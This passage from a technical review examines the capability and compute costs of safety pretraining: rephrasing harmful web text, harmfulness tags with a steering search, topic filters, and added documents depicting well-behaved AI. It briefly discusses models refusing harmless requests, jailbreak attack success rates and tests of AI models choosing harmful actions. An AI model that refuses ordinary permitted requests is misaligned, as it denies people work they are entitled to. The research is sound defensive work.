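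The benefits of rephrasing may also have little to do with safety. The rewriting model has 8 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as SafeLM, and training a small model on a larger one's writing often improves it. A fair comparison would include a model trained on an equal amount of harmless text rewritten by the same 8-billion-parameter model. Without that comparison, the measured effect of rephrasing on capability includes the effect of training on a stronger model's prose. Frontier developers don't have a much stronger model to do the rewriting, so they should not count on the same improvement.

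### A second set of runs with the same data

Sam and colleagues, who include most of the SafeLM team, later trained models of the same size with the same rewritten datasets. They wanted to know when in pretraining to introduce the safety text, so they started it at the beginning, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. A model that never gets it trains on safe text only. Their results also provide a rough check on the earlier ones:

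| Safety text starts | GSM8K | TriviaQA | PIQA | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 7.4% | 12.7% | 76.6% | 37.2% |
| After 20% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| After 60% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Never | 4.9% | 6.0% | 75.1% | 36.1% |

On GSM8K, the model with all the safety text scored 2.5 points higher here than the one trained on only the safest text, whereas in the SafeLM table it scored a point lower. The simplest explanation is that mathematics scores this low vary by a few points from run to run, and that refusal and moral text has no consistent effect on them.

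Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier safety text seems mildly beneficial, and suggest that models learn efficiently from high-quality synthetic data. But TriviaQA accounts for nearly all of the 1.1-point difference between the first and last rows, and the two papers disagree on that test. Adding the safety text to the safest pages lowered the TriviaQA score by 1.3 points in the SafeLM table but doubled it in the later runs. The scores also differ greatly in level (about 34% against 6 to 13%), so the two papers probably ran the test differently, for instance with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

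The comparison also leaves out a model trained on raw data, the baseline that matters most to a developer. It can show that rephrasing harmful pages is better than dropping them, but not that rephrasing avoids any loss of capability. Together, the two papers support the modest conclusion that rephrasing changes average scores by about a point or less in either direction in models of this size.

### The missing row for the tagged model

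The SafeLM paper bases its claim of undiminished performance on a table that has no row for a model trained with harmfulness tags. The paper's best safety result, an attack success rate of about 8%, comes from the tagged model combined with the search that steers it away from the tag. Sam and colleagues trained versions with and without tags, but their capability table gives one set of scores for each start time and doesn't indicate which version they belong to.

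The tags themselves probably reduce capability only slightly, because they leave most of the corpus unchanged. Korbak and colleagues put a control token on every segment, whereas the SafeLM tags appear only in unsafe text, before about 5% of words. The developers chose this rate over 3% and 10% because it gave the lowest attack success rate, but they don't report capability scores for the three rates.

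The search could reduce capability more, because it discards half of the candidate continuations at each step, however improbable the tag is. If a user asks for a bread recipe, the tag may be extremely unlikely after every candidate, but the search still discards half of them based on tiny differences in the tag's probability, and some of those may be the better answers. Discarding only the candidates for which that probability exceeds a fixed threshold would avoid this, but the threshold would have to be chosen.

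Ordinary benchmarks would mostly miss such an effect even if the table had the extra row. Seven of the nine are multiple-choice tests, usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. The model writes nothing, so the search never runs. A developer considering tags should ask for scores on tasks where the model writes long answers with the search switched on.

### Over-refusal

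In the first version of *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues report a modest effect on over-refusal in the introduction but none in the results section. In the abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS conference version, they report no performance degradation on general tasks and do not mention over-refusal, so the abstract does not resolve the conflict.

Both statements could be true because the over-refusal test was limited. The results section compares a model with standard pretraining and one with safety pretraining, but leaves out the version that uses the search, which had the lowest attack success rate. The finding of no over-refusal therefore doesn't cover that version. The test also used only 300 harmless requests. If a model refused a tenth of them, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about five percentage points, and a company with millions of users would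 care about a smaller increase in refusals than that.

Sam and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, to compare the different start times under both ways of generating answers. With ordinary generation, models that got the safety text earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With the search, they refused them slightly more often, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that earlier training ties the tag more closely to text that really is unsafe, so the search filters more precisely. This would explain the better answers but not the extra refusals.

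The search can also end in a refusal if the model produces the tag itself, because generation then stops and the developer has to show the user a standard refusal message. Sam and colleagues count these cases separately, but comparisons of over-refusal rates should include them, since the user gets no answer either way.

The over-refusal therefore more likely comes from the search, and the rewritten text probably has little effect or slightly reduces it. The increase is small, but everyday instructions are an easy test. A model that refuses some of them will probably refuse more of the harmless questions about drugs, weapons or sex that the first paper used.

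### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues based their added documents on the 2,671 test scenarios drawn from articles and other writing about AI safety. For each scenario, they had other language models write roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI meets a similar situation and acts well. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, which were based on textbooks, so that they could check whether the effect carried over to new situations.

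They tried three schedules. The first spread 5 billion tokens of these documents through pretraining and another 500 million through midtraining. A second used only the 500 million in midtraining. In the third, a finished base model trained for another billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from the new documents and half repeated from the midtraining mix. They ran all three schedules on the unfiltered corpus and again on the corpus from which they had filtered out discussion of AI. After identical post-training, the models had these scores:

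| Corpus | Added documents | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Unfiltered | Throughout training | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Unfiltered | In midtraining | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Unfiltered | After midtraining | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Filtered | None | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
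| Filtered | Throughout training | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Filtered | In midtraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Filtered | After midtraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The other three benchmarks test how well a model follows precise instructions, recalls obscure facts and handles the letters in words. On the unfiltered corpus, none of these scores changed by more than two points.

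### Whether the safety tax is minimal

Tice and colleagues describe the result as a "minimal safety tax" and put the capability loss at no more than four percentage points on average. "Minimal" is a fair description of the effort involved, since the developer only adds documents to an existing mix.

On capability, it is too generous to the model that had the documents throughout training. Averaging the seven scores before rounding gives a drop of 4.6 points, from 49.3 to 44.7. That puts the model level with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model. Tice and colleagues list Llama 2 7B for comparison and take its MMLU score from Meta's paper. The losses were uneven, with ARC Easy and PIQA each falling by 11 points. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the drop removed about two thirds of the model's margin above guessing.

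They also write that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent. That is true of the model that got the documents throughout training, but in both models trained on the unfiltered corpus that got the documents late in training, MMLU fell from 0.53 to 0.47, which is too large a drop to be explained by sampling error.

Their first explanation for the losses is that the developers of the web corpus had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text would lower the scores. This fits the results on the unfiltered corpus, where scores fell on the tuned benchmarks and barely changed on the others. It fits the results on the filtered corpus less well, because adding the same kind of documents throughout training lowered GSM8K by 11 points but did not lower ARC Easy or PIQA. In the pretraining and midtraining runs, the documents can't have lowered scores by displacing other text,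 because they were added on top of the usual number of tokens.

The same paper also reports results for models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus similar documents in which the AI behaves badly, added on the same three schedules. Their PIQA scores were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.63, almost identical to the 0.55, 0.58 and 0.63 of the models given documents about good behaviour. So the loss on PIQA doesn't depend on whether the AI in the documents behaves well. It must come from something both sets of documents share, such as their style or the way the developers inserted them. MMLU, however, fell only with documents about good behaviour. When documents about bad behaviour were added late, it was 0.53 and 0.52.

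Part of the loss on PIQA may also come from the test's format. The unfiltered model scores 66% here, while the model in *Deep Ignorance*, which shares its pretraining checkpoint, scored 76% before any post-training. Post-training, or the way the questions were asked, seems to have lowered the score by ten points before any documents were added. If the format affects some models more than others, some of the apparent loss in common sense is an effect of the format.

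Tice and colleagues also mention that the models with documents throughout training saw their data in a different order, and they again had only one run per setting. Chance variation between runs best explains a loss that moves from one benchmark to another when the corpus changes, but some concern remains because all three models with added documents on the unfiltered corpus scored below their baseline. On the filtered corpus, the changes were −1.1, +0.6 and −0.1 points. The six models lost about 1.5 points on average, but the comparisons depend on only two baselines, and an unusually good run for the unfiltered baseline would make three of the results look worse than they are.

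A reasonable estimate is therefore a loss of zero to two points for documents added late, and possibly more for documents added throughout. Adding them late also kept most of the improvement in behaviour, so a developer has little reason to add them throughout. None of the seven benchmarks tests for over-refusal, although documents that praise an AI for holding back might make a model hold back too often.

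### Added text in larger models

Work published in 2026 has concentrated on adding text late. OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* on its alignment research blog in March. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites it alongside a May post from Anthropic and a paper on midtraining with a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. This work is mainly about how far the safety benefit generalises. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, compares synthetic documents about compassion with question-and-answer pairs of similar content to see which produces behaviour that carries over better to new situations. The attention from large developers suggests that they find the method practical, but does not show how it affects capability.

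Whether the losses at 6.9 billion parameters would carry over to a frontier model depends largely on how much added text the method needs. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough at any scale or whether the number must grow with the corpus. If their 5.5 billion tokens sufficed for a corpus of 15 trillion, the added text would be about 0.04% of the total, which seems unlikely to noticeably lower general ability. If the share has to stay at 1%, the developer would need 150 billion tokens. Language models would have to write nearly all of that text, so any quirks in their style would appear in about 1% of the new model's training data.

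## Computing the cost of scoring, tagging and rewriting the text

The share of training compute needed to process a corpus depends mainly on the size of the processing model relative to the model being trained. A scorer with 7 billion parameters can use more compute than training a small research model, but only about 2% of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters. A developer therefore has to recalculate the percentage for its own models instead of using one from a small experiment.

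### Formulas for scoring and rewriting

Scoring a token takes one forward pass (2 FLOPs per classifier parameter), while training on it takes 6 FLOPs per model parameter. If the classifier reads the whole corpus once, the number of tokens cancels out:

scoring ÷ training = classifier parameters ÷ (3 × model parameters)

If the classifier reads only part of the corpus, the ratio shrinks in proportion. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these only the active parameters count, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

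A rewriting model has to read the original and write the new version. Writing a token also takes one forward pass, so every token costs 2 FLOPs per parameter whether the model reads it or writes it:

rewriting ÷ training = share of tokens rewritten × (1 + output length ÷ input length) × rewriter parameters ÷ (3 × model parameters)

When the rewritten text is as long as the original, the bracket equals 2. If an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites 4% of the corpus for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the rewriting takes 0.04 × 2 × 8 ÷ 300, or about 0.2%, of the training compute. A model that writes documents from scratch has little input text to process. If those documents make up 1% of the training text and the model that writes them is as large as the one being trained, generating them takes about 0.3% of the training compute.

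A share of 4% is realistic if the developer rewrites only text that promotes harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 3 million web pages from three common sources. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages promoted harm, depending on the source. Another 3.4% to 10.6% only discussed it, as news reports and health advice do. A developer who rewrites both kinds might have to rewrite up to 14.5% of pages.

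### The bill for a biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues itemised the compute for their most expensive filter, which used the blocklist and the classifier in both pretraining and midtraining:

| Step | FLOPs | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic examples for the classifier | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
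| Scoring flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Scoring flagged midtraining documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

Training took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, so the filter added 0.83%. Generating labels and examples and training the classifier took about 70% of the filter's compute, and this amount would stay the same for a larger run. If the model and the corpus were both ten times larger, training compute would rise 100-fold and scoring compute only tenfold. The filter would then add about 0.03%, provided the same classifier was still accurate enough. A filter for another topic would need its own labels and classifier.

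The largest item, generating the synthetic examples, may be overstated. The table attributes these examples to the 70-billion-parameter model, but according to the description of the method, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles. If the smaller model did this work and the calculation assumed the larger one, the filter added only about 0.5% to the compute, and the one-off steps made up a little under half of that addition.

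The blocklist keeps the compute needed for scoring low because it runs on ordinary processors and clears 91.58% of pretraining documents. The remaining 8.42% seem to contain a disproportionate share of the text. The pretraining line in the table corresponds to a 395-million-parameter classifier processing about 88 billion tokens, or 18% of the corpus. Long documents probably account for the difference, because they are more likely to contain two blocklisted terms.

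Without the blocklist, the classifier would have had to read all 550 billion tokens, and screening the text would have added about 2% to training compute. The blocklist cut that by more than half. Using a small classifier saved more, because a 7-billion-parameter classifier reading all the text would have added about 25%.

### Scoring and rewriting for SafeLM

Maini and colleagues did use a scorer of that size, Qwen 2.5-7B, to score the pretraining data for a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. The final scores combined Qwen's with those of a much smaller classifier, so Qwen must have processed every scored page.

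It is less clear how much of the corpus this covers. According to the abstract, a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples filtered 600 billion tokens. That description fits the small classifier better than Qwen. The corpus also included mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks, which may not have needed scoring.

If Qwen processed 600 billion tokens, the training budget that Sam and colleagues give for the same setup, scoring took 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1.4 times the 6.1 × 10²¹ used for training. If it processed half as many tokens, scoring took about 0.7 times as much compute as training. Both estimates leave out the compute for processing the scoring instructions and generating the short reason given with each score.

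Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Writing them took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and reading originals of similar length would have taken as much again, for a total of 3.2 × 10²¹, or about half the training compute. On these assumptions, scoring and rewriting together took about 1.9 times as much compute as training the model. The paper's review of related work mentions a synthetic dataset of 300 billion tokens, which would triple the compute for rewriting.

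The cost looks very different for a large model. Here are the same processing steps as a percentage of training compute, for SafeLM and for a model with 100 billion active parameters:

| Processing step | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model scores every token | 137% | 2.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model rewrites a sixth of the text | 52% | 0.9% |
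| 9-billion-parameter model labels every token | 176% | 3.0% |
| 395-million-parameter classifier scores every token | 7.7% | 0.13% |

The cost of SafeLM's pipeline is therefore a poor argument against a frontier company using a similar one. But a scorer that costs 2% of a very large training run is still expensive, and a developer would want to know how much more accurate it is than a smaller scorer.

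### A small classifier for single tokens

Rathi and Radford faced this choice when they built their token filter. They had a good way of labelling medical tokens, but it took a lot of compute because it involved running Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, and examining its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

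They rejected labelling the whole corpus this way as "prohibitively expensive". It would have cost about 1.7 times as much as training their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They add that this kind of tool tends to be worse at classification than a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. So they used the tool to label a sample of documents and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from that sample.

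The small classifier combines two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing may depend on the words that follow. The paper gives its size as 224 million parameters, which seems to be the size of each model. If so, scoring every token took about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and would take 0.15% as much as training a model with 100 billion active parameters.

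A larger general-purpose classifier would have performed worse and used more compute. ModernBERT-large, the 395-million-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues used, had an F1 score of 0.794, compared with 0.856 for the final small classifier. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that are flagged). Part of the gain came from pretraining the small classifier on a mix that was half medical papers.

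A blocklist may not save a token filter much compute. Most documents in this corpus contained some medical text, so a blocklist that caught nearly all of it would have flagged most of them. It would flag fewer documents for a rarer subject, such as weapons.

### Why the GPU time can exceed the estimate

Developers pay for processor time rather than FLOPs. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), while training took about 15,632 GPU-hours. Filtering therefore used 18% as much processor time as training, although it needed less than 1% of the FLOPs.

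Scoring the flagged documents would have taken about 40 GPU-hours at the speed the GPUs reached in training. The cluster was probably idle most of the time, perhaps while the blocklist ran on CPUs. A developer could avoid much of this waste by running the blocklist on cheaper machines first.

When a model rewrites text, the gap between the processors' actual and peak speed is harder to close. The model writes one token at a time, so the processor must fetch the parameters from memory for each token and spends much of its time moving data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest open rephrasing projects, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours, or about 9,200 tokens per second on each processor. If the originals were about as long as the new text, the processors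 ran at about 6% of their peak speed, compared with the 56% that O'Brien and colleagues reached in training.

If these speeds fall in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 14,000 GPU-hours to write the 100 billion tokens for SafeLM. Sam and colleagues needed about 5,000 GPU-hours to train a model of SafeLM's size, so the rewriting would use nearly three times as many GPU-hours as the training, even though it needs half as much arithmetic. A developer planning to rewrite text should therefore measure the rewriter's speed on a sample instead of relying on FLOPs.

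The formulas also leave out failed attempts. According to *It's All Training* (2026), which describes training models entirely on synthetic text, producing the final corpus took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploratory development took the rest.

A processed corpus can serve many models. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a 7-billion-parameter classifier took about 370 GPU-hours to label 7.94 million images. That is as much compute as three of the study's pretraining runs, but the study had 21 runs, so labelling added only 14% to their total of 2,581 GPU-hours. Processing also takes a smaller share of compute as models grow. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing synthetic text took 26.7% of the GPU-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

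### Developers who already rewrite their text

Many developers now rephrase web text to improve its quality rather than its safety. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that includes about 2 trillion rephrased tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased from the web, for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues achieved, writing 6.5 trillion tokens would take nearly 200,000 H100-hours.

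A developer with such a pipeline can change the instructions for harmful pages it already rewrites at almost no extra cost. The added costs are for scoring pages and rewriting harmful ones that the pipeline would otherwise have skipped. It might have skipped many, because rephrasing pipelines often select high-quality pages. But even if the developer had to rewrite an additional 4% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, that would be 600 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the rephrased web text made for Trinity Large.

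A smaller rewriter could further reduce the compute needed. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriters with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and found no consistent benefit above about 1 billion, even when the model trained on the rewritten text had 6.2 billion. Replacing SafeLM's 8-billion-parameter rewriter with a 1-billion-parameter one would reduce the compute for rewriting by a factor of eight.

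However, they measured benchmark scores, and safe rephrasing is harder because the rewriter must keep the facts, recognise what is harmful about them and explain it accurately. One of their more complicated prompts did work better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with smaller ones. A developer should check a sample of rewritten harmful pages before choosing the cheapest model.

### What tags add to training and to each reply

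Tagging needs the same scoring as filtering. At SafeLM's 5% rate, the tags lengthen the corpus by less than 1% even if 15% of it is unsafe. If a developer keeps the number of training tokens fixed, the tags add no compute but displace a little ordinary text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the same trade-off with longer insertions. Its added reflections fit inside the fixed 2,048-token stretches that the model trains on, so a training step takes no more compute.

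The search that steers a finished model away from the tag, which Maini and colleagues call Safe Beam Search, can cost far more. At each step it extends each of *k* partial replies with the *N* most probable next tokens, and runs the model on all *k* × *N* candidates to check for the tag. Ordinary generation needs one forward pass per token. The pass that checks a candidate also gives the probabilities for the token after it, which the software can reuse if that candidate survives. The cost is then:

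Safe Beam Search ≈ *k* × *N* forward passes per token of the reply

The search discards half the candidates and must still have *k* left, so *N* must be at least 2. The smallest version, with one partial reply and two candidates, doubles the compute. With *k* and *N* both 4, a 500-token reply takes 8,000 passes instead of 500. A processor can check many candidates at once, so the user need not wait 16 times as long, but each processor can serve fewer users.

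For a popular model, this soon exceeds every other cost of curation. The extra compute equals that of the whole training run once the model has written this many tokens:

3 × training tokens ÷ (*k* × *N* − 1)

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with *k* and *N* both set to 4, that is 3 trillion tokens. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day would produce that many in a month.

A version that uses less compute seems possible. The tag is in the model's vocabulary, so ordinary generation already computes its probability at every step. The developer could generate replies normally and start the search only when this probability passes a threshold. Most replies would then need no extra compute. Maini and colleagues' lowest attack success rates come from the full search, though, so the developer would have to test whether the threshold version does as well.

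### Expert labels and wrongly flagged text

None of these estimates includes people's time. O'Brien and colleagues could start from 24,453 papers collected for the WMDP test as relevant to biological threats, and another 66,360 on general biology. A developer filtering a subject with no such collection would have to pay experts to make one.

Models can do most of the labelling if experts check them. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to narrow a million web pages down to about 50,000 candidates, and two specialists each labelled a sample of 491 pages. At five minutes a page, that is about 80 hours of work in total, plus time to discuss disagreements. The team used the labelled pages to test a prompt for GPT-4o, which then labelled the training data for a smaller classifier.

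A token-level filter can also be trained on coarser labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels that a language model had given to whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels. Labeling errors mattered more than coarseness, and when they flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text.

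This loss matters more to a developer with less good text. The 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cite is for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, not the classifier they trained, so more than half of the documents the blocklist flags are false positives. Using the blocklist alone in pretraining saves about 0.2% of the training compute, but it removes 8.42% of pretraining documents, compared with 0.94% when the classifier also checks the flagged documents at a lenient threshold. For a developer short of good text, the compute saved does not justify the extra loss.

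Such a shortage is plausible even though the web is huge. Su and colleagues note that the filters behind two popular datasets remove about 90% of the data to improve quality, which leaves too little for a run of 15 trillion tokens. The remaining text may also be harder to filter for safety. Mendu and colleagues found that pages that only discuss harm made up 10.6% of FineWeb, a cleaned dataset, but 3.4% of the raw web crawl, because cleaning leaves a larger share of news, health and law. Most of their classifier's false positives were pages that only reported something harmful.

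Replacing the lost text by rephrasing the remaining pages takes fairly little compute. If a filter wrongly removed 5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a small model running at the speed Niklaus and colleagues reached could write 750 billion replacement tokens in about 23,000 GPU-hours. But the new text could not restore facts that appeared only on the removed pages.

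## Budgeting the training runs needed to test a change

Filtering a corpus can take less than 1% of the compute of a training run, but measuring its effect on the model takes at least one more run. Testing a change to post-training takes much less compute, because the developer can run the old recipe and the new one on copies of the same base model. Tice and colleagues could have repeated their supervised fine-tuning nearly 140 times with the compute needed to train one new base model.

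### The price of a 6.9-billion-parameter experiment

The 20,000 or so H100-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for each full run fit the compute that O'Brien and colleagues measured for a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text:

3.14 × 10²² FLOPs ÷ (20,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second

This is 440 teraFLOPs per second for each chip, or about 44% of an H100's peak speed. O'Brien and colleagues reached 56%, so 20,000 may be a rounded figure that includes some lost time.

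An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices depend on who is counting. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53. A full run therefore costs between $55,000 and $71,000. At $2.95, the bill for an experiment grows like this:

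| Design | Runs | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full run | 1 | 20,000 | $59,000 |
| One changed model and one baseline | 2 | 40,000 | $118,000 |
| Four arms, one run each | 4 | 80,000 | $236,000 |
| Four arms, three runs each | 12 | 240,000 | $708,000 |
| Two arms, 16 runs each | 32 | 640,000 | $1.9 million |

An arm is one version of the training data, and repeated runs of an arm differ only in their random seed. Tice and colleagues ran each of their four main arms once. The twelve-run design would take 83 times as much processor time as the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, even when the filter's total includes the hours its processors were probably idle.

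These are prices for a small model. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, twelve runs would cost about $71 million.

### Variation between training runs

The number of runs a developer needs depends on how much scores vary by chance from one run to the next. For a conventional test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the rule is roughly:

runs per arm ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ *d*)²

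Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in their seed, and *d* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. If σ is half a point and the developer wants to detect a loss of one point, about four runs per arm are enough. If σ is one point, each arm needs 16 runs. Halving *d* also quadruples the number of runs.

An experiment with one run per arm can't estimate σ, the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs. The difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8σ, so a two-point drop in average benchmark scores would be clear evidence of lost capability if σ were 0.3 points, but could easily be chance if σ were one point. Most of the studies behind the capability estimates for filtering, tagging and added text don't provide an estimate of σ.

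The error bars in these papers don't measure variation between training runs. Those of Tice and colleagues cover only variation in the wording of the prompt, and their results for checkpoints throughout midtraining all come from the same run, so chance effects in that run could affect all of them. Those of Sam and colleagues cover variation over five samples of a model's answers. Their results using the search that steers the model away from the harmfulness tag have no error bars because the output is deterministic.

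The missing seeds matter much less for the safety results. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of harmful choices by the base model from 45% to 9%, and chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a change that large. But it could explain a capability loss of one or two points, so an experiment can be large enough to show that a method works and still be too small to measure the capability loss.

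More seeds would have meant fewer arms or smaller models. Tice and colleagues chose to train several less capable models, to cover more kinds of data, rather than fewer models capable of advanced misbehaviour. Models of this size can't manage long tasks with tools, so the team had to test behaviour with short two-choice questions. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both this project and *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that the compute budget forced them to use simple models.

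A developer who can afford only a few extra runs should probably use them to repeat the baseline. Every other arm is compared with the baseline, so an unusually good or bad baseline run would distort every comparison. Two more baseline runs would cost $118,000 and give a rough first estimate of σ. A cheaper check is to repeat only midtraining, from the same checkpoint with the data in a different order, but this misses variation that arises before midtraining.

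### Ladders of small models

Several kinds of experiment use much less compute than a full run. The table gives approximate H100 time per arm, before any post-training. Where the model's developers published no hours, the figure is based on the same 440 teraFLOPs per second.

| Experiment | H100-hours per arm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full run, 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 20,000 | $59,000 |
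| Full run, 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| Midtraining only, 6.9 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1,800 | $5,400 |
| Full run, 1.8 billion parameters, 36 billion tokens | 250 | $740 |
| Continued training, 6.9 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 36 | $110 |

The 1.8-billion-parameter run is the largest in a series of models of increasing size, with a curve fitted to their losses, like the series Rathi and Radford trained to test their token filter. The 36 billion tokens in the table follow the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so the smaller models add little to the total. Rathi and Radford needed only two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, for models up to 521 million parameters and eight for the two largest.

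A ladder of model sizes shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with size, which a single larger model can't. It also makes it practical to repeat runs with different random seeds, since 80 runs of the 1.8-billion-parameter model would take about as much compute as one run by Tice and colleagues.

The drawback of small models is that they can do very little. When Rathi and Radford gave multiple-choice tests to models below 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect, so they had to rely on loss at those sizes. Even at 1.8 billion, models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on the relevant tests, so the researchers switched to a corpus of educational pages. The need for a measurable baseline also influenced which subject they filtered.

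Extrapolating from small models to large ones adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is 25,000 to 130,000 times the compute of the largest model in such a ladder. Suppose the filtered models' loss scales as compute to the power −0.049, and the unfiltered models' loss as compute to the power −0.050. A handful of small runs could easily fail to reveal that difference. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, it produces a 1.2% gap in loss, which by the rough rule from Kaplan and colleagues is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the training compute.

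### Branching from a shared checkpoint

When two arms use the same text for the first part of training, the developer can train that part once, save the model, and continue from the saved copy in different ways. If *n* arms separate after a fraction *f* of training, the total cost in full runs is:

*f* + *n* × (1 − *f*)

Four arms that branch from a shared run after 90% of training use as much compute as 1.3 full runs, instead of 4. Branching also removes some noise from the comparison, since all the arms share the same early training. But they also share anything unusual about that early training, so the result may hold only for that checkpoint. Researchers also can't use this method to learn how text seen before the branch affects the model.

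The experiment by Sam and colleagues, who varied when the safety text began, is well suited to sharing checkpoints. It needs seven models: one trained on safe text only, and two for each start time (after 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining), with and without harmfulness tags. Training them separately would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, or $103,000. The models whose safety text begins after 20% or 60% are the same as the safe-text-only model up to that point, so sharing checkpoints would cut the cost to the equivalent of 5.4 runs, or about $80,000.

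They tested the models straight after pretraining, then after instruction tuning that included some refusals. They also tested them after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics, since even harmless training can weaken refusals. The best time to start turned out to depend on how the model generates its answers:

- With ordinary generation, the base models and the instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety text began after 20% or 60% of training. After the mathematics, a start at about 20% was best.
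- With the search that steers away from the tag, starting at the beginning was best at all three points.
- Against an automated attack that looks for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, models using the search held up best if the safety text had begun after 20% or 60%. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference.

The abstract's summary, that earlier is generally better, is therefore too simple. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge before it is trained on safety text, but that the search needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which takes longer to build. Another result supports their point about the search. A simple classifier that used only the model's internal activity to tell harmful pages from safe ones did best on models trained with the tags from the beginning.

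The paper acknowledges a confound in its design. A model that starts seeing safety text later also sees less of it in total, so the effect of timing is mixed up with the effect of quantity. The paper responds that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters in its own right. But chance variation between runs would also produce an uneven pattern across four start times, and the paper's error bars don't cover that variation.

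A better test would add an arm that fits the full amount of safety text into the last 40% of training. If it branched from the existing checkpoint, this arm would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000. Repeating the arms that start at 20% and 60% with new seeds would also help.

### Changing only the end of training

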